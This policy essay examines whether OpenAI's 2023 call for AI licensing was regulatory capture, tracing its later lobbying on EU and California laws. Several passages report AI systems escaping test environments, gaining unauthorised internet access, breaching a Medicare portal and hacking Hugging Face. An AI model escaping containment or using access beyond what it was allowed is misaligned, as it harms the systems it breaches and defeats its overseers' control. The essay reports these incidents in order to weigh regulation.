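Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities even if it falls below the compute threshold, so the Act already allows regulation by capability.

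The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small company, €15 million could be many times 3% of turnover, so the maximum fine is proportionally heaviest for the companies least able to pay it.

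SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its fullest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, release summaries of their risk assessments with new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

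There are still few good measurements of what either law costs a developer, but the thresholds cap the relative burden. If full compliance with SB 53 cost the same hypothetical $5 million, it would take at most 1% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047's threshold, it would have added at most 5% to the cost of training a covered model. Legislators can evidently write a rule that mainly burdens the leading companies. It is less certain that Congress would have done so for a licence, since the Blumenthal-Hawley outline had no exemption based on size.

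### Competition without a licence

The American market since 2023 gives some idea of what a licence might have prevented. In April 2026, the House committees began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and they published their findings in November. They concluded that businesses from startups to the Fortune 500, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with the leading American systems. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

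By several measures these challengers are close behind the leaders. Raschka measured the lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much for the model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, and that Kimi scored 55 on another independent index to Claude's 58.

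Gurley predicted that open models would be the incumbents' biggest threat, and on this evidence he was right. The evidence that a licence would have stopped those models is weaker. An American agency could not have prevented Moonshot from training a model in China, but it could have barred American companies from using unlicensed models, which would have taken away a cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the licence had covered only American developers, it would have burdened Amazon and any domestic startup while leaving the Chinese models free to download.

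The absence of a licence did not produce many American challengers either. The committees found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers wanted. Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days later, but it was already an established company. The committees said that Chinese developers had state investment and subsidised computing, and that they gained much of their ability by harvesting the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The need for money and chips seems to have kept out more American entrants than regulation did, as Altman had suggested to Booker.

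In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### What the public might have gained

Gurley's definition of capture requires a net loss to society, so whether a licence would have qualified depends on both the harm it might have prevented and the competition it might have reduced.

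Some of the dangers Altman described in 2023 have become more concrete. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). That autumn, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026). The incident falls well short of the self-copying model Altman described to Kennedy, but it is a containment failure at the company that asked for the licence.

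The evidence on hacking is also stronger than in 2023, though it conflicts on how dangerous open models are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a test in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it in six or seven. Two months later, according to the House report, an American developer found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months before. That developer competes with Zhipu and has a reason to stress the danger, but a federal standards agency also rated the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. An attacker also used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks, according to the same report. None of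 this evidence concerns biological agents, the gravest danger on Altman's list.

A licence would have helped with some of these problems more than others. OpenAI's containment failure involved a research model, so a licence to release models would have come too late to prevent it. A licence to develop models might have required better containment beforehand, if the agency had known what to require. OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped on its own, so the agency's power to halt training would have mattered more with a company less willing to stop.

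For failures like this, disclosure rules may achieve much of what a licence would, with fewer drawbacks. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). A legal reporting deadline would have shortened that delay without keeping any rival off the market. Liability, the remedy Hawley preferred, also suits a case like this because the victim can identify a company with the money to pay. It works badly when a criminal uses downloaded model weights or when the damage exceeds the developer's assets.

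The safety case for licensing is therefore strongest for very capable open-weight models, because their release can't be reversed and only a check beforehand can prevent it. These models also put the most pressure on the incumbents' prices. A licence limited to the few systems above 10²⁶ operations would have reduced competition little so far, but it would have missed the Chinese models that worry the House committees. A capability threshold low enough to include them would have reduced competition much more. Its safety benefit would depend on China adopting a similar rule. Otherwise, an American refusal to license a model would be effective only until a Chinese company published an equally capable one, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese model is about three months behind.

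## Whether OpenAI acted like a company seeking protection

Nobody outside OpenAI can observe why Altman called for licensing, but different motives would lead to different behaviour afterwards. If OpenAI wanted protection, it should have kept pressing for licensing whenever Congress might enact it, and resisted rules that would cost it more than they cost its rivals. If it sincerely feared its own technology, it should have accepted binding rules on itself and wanted them more as its models improved. Or it may have wanted goodwill or a delay before harsher rules arrived, in which case it should have sounded cooperative whenever politicians were worried and opposed particular bills once they might pass.

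### Altman's financial interest

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered under oath that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI," according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

Altman's Senate answer was incomplete because it did not mention his indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. He confirmed that interest in May 2026 while testifying in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer challenged him over the omission, according to Yellow's *Altman Concedes Indirect OpenAI Stake At Federal Trial*. A court document also showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to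 Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

An advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict does not settle how candid Altman had been with the Senate.

These holdings are weaker evidence about the licence than they may seem. They gave Altman a reason to want OpenAI to grow, but he would have had that reason with or without a licence. A company can also want fewer rivals even if its chief executive owns no shares. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed at the same trial that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Altman's answer may have made the senators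 less suspicious of his proposal than they should have been, but it is poor evidence for any of the three explanations.

### Lobbying in Europe

OpenAI had been lobbying on the EU's AI Act since before ChatGPT existed. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on European Commission documents that Time obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees, worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", met Commission officials in June 2022. That classification would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

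In the white paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could pass for a person's work. It wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and instead gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told Time that it supported having a separate category for these models.

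Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but opposed making them a legal minimum. This is a fair complaint about OpenAI's sincerity. Altman strengthened it in May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

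The lobbying also doesn't fit very well with the idea that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. A high-risk label would have burdened every developer of general-purpose models and, by the fixed-cost argument, hurt small ones most. A company that wanted a barrier to entry therefore had a reason to accept the label. OpenAI instead joined Microsoft and Google in asking for lighter requirements, as almost any company would.

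The white paper came eight months before the hearing and concerned much weaker models. In February 2023, OpenAI published its views on more powerful ones in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which called for independent audits before new systems were released and said the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing they used for training. OpenAI could consistently think that GPT-3's successors needed many more rules than GPT-3 did, and its later record is evidence of whether it held that view.

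### California in 2024

California's SB 1047 would have regulated OpenAI in its home state. The bill would have required developers of models above its cost threshold to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, but not to get a licence. The state's attorney general could have sued those developers.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any specific provision. He said the bill covered any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt a company, and that it required developers to do only what they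 had already promised. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, said publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill had been proposed.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill is evidence against Altman's sincerity, since the bill required less than he had recommended to Kennedy. It best fits the explanation that OpenAI wanted goodwill, because the company supported regulation in general but opposed a bill that was close to passing. Someone who thinks OpenAI sought protection from competitors could point out that the bill burdened the leading companies and exempted small developers, so OpenAI had no competitive reason to want it.

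Kwon's argument for federal rules could reconcile the letter with the testimony, since someone who wants one strong national licence may well object to fifty state laws. But if that was OpenAI's position, it should have welcomed federal approval of new models when a senator raised it.

### The reversal of 2025

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance, as Cruz thought Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's transcript. Two years earlier, Altman had proposed an agency that could refuse or revoke permission for the most powerful models.

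Cruz's question was broader than Altman's old plan, which limited approval to a few frontier models. Altman could have drawn that distinction, as he often had in 2023, but he spoke instead of a light federal framework that would let companies move fast. His stated reason was competition with China, a danger he had also mentioned to Welch in 2023, so he may have changed his mind about which risk was greater. Still, a company hoping for a licence to keep out rivals would not tell the senators who could enact prior approval that it would be a disaster.

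OpenAI had already asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government and get relief from state rules. It counted 781 state AI bills that year. Because the partnership was voluntary, the proposal would have left OpenAI with fewer binding duties than before, which is hard to reconcile with sincerely wanting them. Preemption might have been a reasonable bargain for the public if it had come with a strict federal law.

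The same submission contains the best evidence of protectionism in OpenAI's record. It called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that countries wanting the freest access to American chips should ban Chinese models that created security risks. OpenAI said afterwards that it was not trying to stop people from using DeepSeek. The House committees' later findings suggest that the security concern was real. But Chinese open-weight models were also among OpenAI's cheapest competitors, and the proposal would have shut some of them out of foreign markets without any licensing requirement.

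Political spending by OpenAI's leaders suggests that they did not want licensing. In August 2025 Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund favours a national framework over stricter state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than its own letters, but they suggest that he was more worried about strict regulation than about too little of it.

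### What OpenAI wanted in 2026

OpenAI again called for binding rules in June 2026, when it published a plan for a federal law. The plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed yearly independent audits of large developers, incident reporting, security for unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers. The most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release.

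CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but the plan ruled out any power "to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the plan's most important requirements, including the evaluations and outside audits, depended on unstated prerequisites. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. So OpenAI had kept the testing and audits from Altman's 2023 plan but dropped the licence.

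That same week, Altman was in Washington urging lawmakers to reject proposals for federal approval before release, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked instead for more money and more scientists for government testing. This is the clearest test in the record, because lawmakers were considering something like the 2023 licence and OpenAI opposed it.

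Gurley's supporters can reasonably reply that a company that wanted protection in 2023 might have dropped the licence because it no longer offered much. By 2026 some of OpenAI's strongest low-priced competitors were Chinese, and an American licence would have bound OpenAI more surely than it bound them. If that is why OpenAI changed its position, its later opposition shows that it did not want a licence in 2026 but is weaker evidence of its motives three years earlier. However, this reply makes the accusation compatible with both asking for a licence and fighting one, so OpenAI's conduct can hardly count as evidence for the accusation.

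One part of the plan could favour established companies. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A new developer still waiting for CAISI to evaluate its model could release it to the public but could not sell it to the government.

OpenAI sought stricter regulation after two of its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, a transparency law it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who said such rules could become a "moat" around OpenAI. Kimura also thought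 the protections might be necessary.

OpenAI had made Kimura's argument itself in a 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, where it described compliance costs that "large firms can absorb" but new companies often cannot. But SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies with large revenues, so the new duties would keep out startups only if California later extended the duties to them. They would do more to equalise costs among the leading companies. OpenAI had already paid for stronger monitoring, at what it called great cost and delay to its research, and a legal mandate would make its large rivals pay for it too.

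In September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national rules that would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" but not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. He said the rules should not restrict open weights or entrench incumbents. He also endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's decision, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to back.

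The bills OpenAI endorsed would burden it to different degrees. One would impose screening duties on companies that make synthetic genes, not on OpenAI. Another would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children, which could bind OpenAI directly. A few days later Lehane backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had written more than three years earlier that efforts like its own should submit to such audits.

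Much of the evidence here fits the goodwill explanation. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned, but a week later *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. Two days before those elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) revealed that OpenAI would propose mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. OpenAI had been preparing the campaign since August for a Washington that was likely to be less friendly. None of the proposals listed in the article is a licence.

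Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI's urgency was a response to rapidly improving models. But the models and the political mood changed in the same months, so the timing fits both his explanation and the view that OpenAI was seeking protection. Voluntary action that puts OpenAI at a disadvantage is better evidence of its motives. Altman said in mid-September that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*), and days later OpenAI began its eleven-day pause. A pause gives competitors time to catch up, so fear of the technology explains it and a wish for protection does not, although OpenAI also had to answer for a damaging containment failure.

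### What other large companies wanted

If a licence simply helps incumbents, the other incumbents of 2023 should have wanted one. Microsoft did, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. IBM told the senators that no new agency was needed. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred having existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from a central standards body, to creating a "Department of AI". Meta was giving its models away, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly opposed regulating AI research and development.

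A more careful account can explain most of this by each company's business. IBM sold AI tools to other businesses and was not competing to build the largest models. Meta published its weights, which a licence might have prohibited. Google is harder to explain, because it trained closed frontier models and had as much to gain from a barrier as OpenAI did. It may have feared that an AI agency would interfere with its many other products. That is plausible, but if self-interest can explain both supporting a licence and opposing one, it does not predict much.

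Gurley's examples from telecoms and health care may also be a poor guide to software. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central AI regulator, but it observes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors. Large technology companies have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

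### Bootleggers, Baptists and the other accusers

The investor Marc Andreessen made the accusation before Gurley did. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that some chief executives stood to make money from a government-protected cartel of AI companies. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described how two groups could support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for different reasons. Baptists wanted it on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

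Baptists and bootleggers need not conspire or even like each other. Marcus resembles a Baptist, because he wanted an agency and had no frontier model to protect. One person can also be both, believing that a rule is necessary and knowing that he will profit from it. Yandle's idea therefore doesn't show which kind of supporter Altman was, but it does suggest examining the details of a rule, since Baptists care whether it prevents harm while bootleggers care who may still sell. By that test, Altman's proposed exemption for small developers counts in his favour, but his vagueness about the threshold counts against him.

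Andreessen thought the "bootleggers", those who stand to profit from regulation, usually win. As an investor in startups, he also had money at stake. Two years later, his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same political campaign against strict state AI laws, which fits poorly with his earlier description of OpenAI as a company lobbying for barriers to competition.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about that danger. Hinton's case shows that people with nothing to gain held the fear, but not that the companies also held it.

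Around the same time, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments needed to start discussing very powerful systems before they arrived. Altman wrote in November 2023 that he favoured regulating frontier systems and opposed regulatory capture. He had given the same assurance in his testimony, but its credibility depends on how OpenAI acted afterwards.

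In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a co-host of the podcast whose conference had hosted Gurley, made the same accusation against Anthropic, writing that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption makes the charge of blocking startups weak, but Anthropic could still benefit if the law burdened its large competitors. OpenAI was no longer the obvious target because it had by then asked for relief from binding state rules, while Anthropic was backing them.

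### What policy experts feared

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande studied capture more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. Gurley's fear, that incumbents would obtain strict rules to keep out competitors, was not their main concern.

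Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss, came up as a channel for industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and the control of information in nine. The media and the prestige of industry figures came up in seven each. Altman's friendly reception in the Senate, where Kennedy came close to offering him the regulator's job, looks like an example of both agenda-setting and prestige.

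The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often a channel changes a law, and the 17 experts the researchers selected do not represent everyone who works on AI policy. Interviews with outside experts also can't establish what Altman wanted. They are more useful for suggesting other kinds of influence to look for. A critic who looked only for barriers to entry would have missed most of what OpenAI asked for between 2024 and mid-2026, when it opposed SB 1047, sought relief from state laws and argued against giving the government power to block a model.
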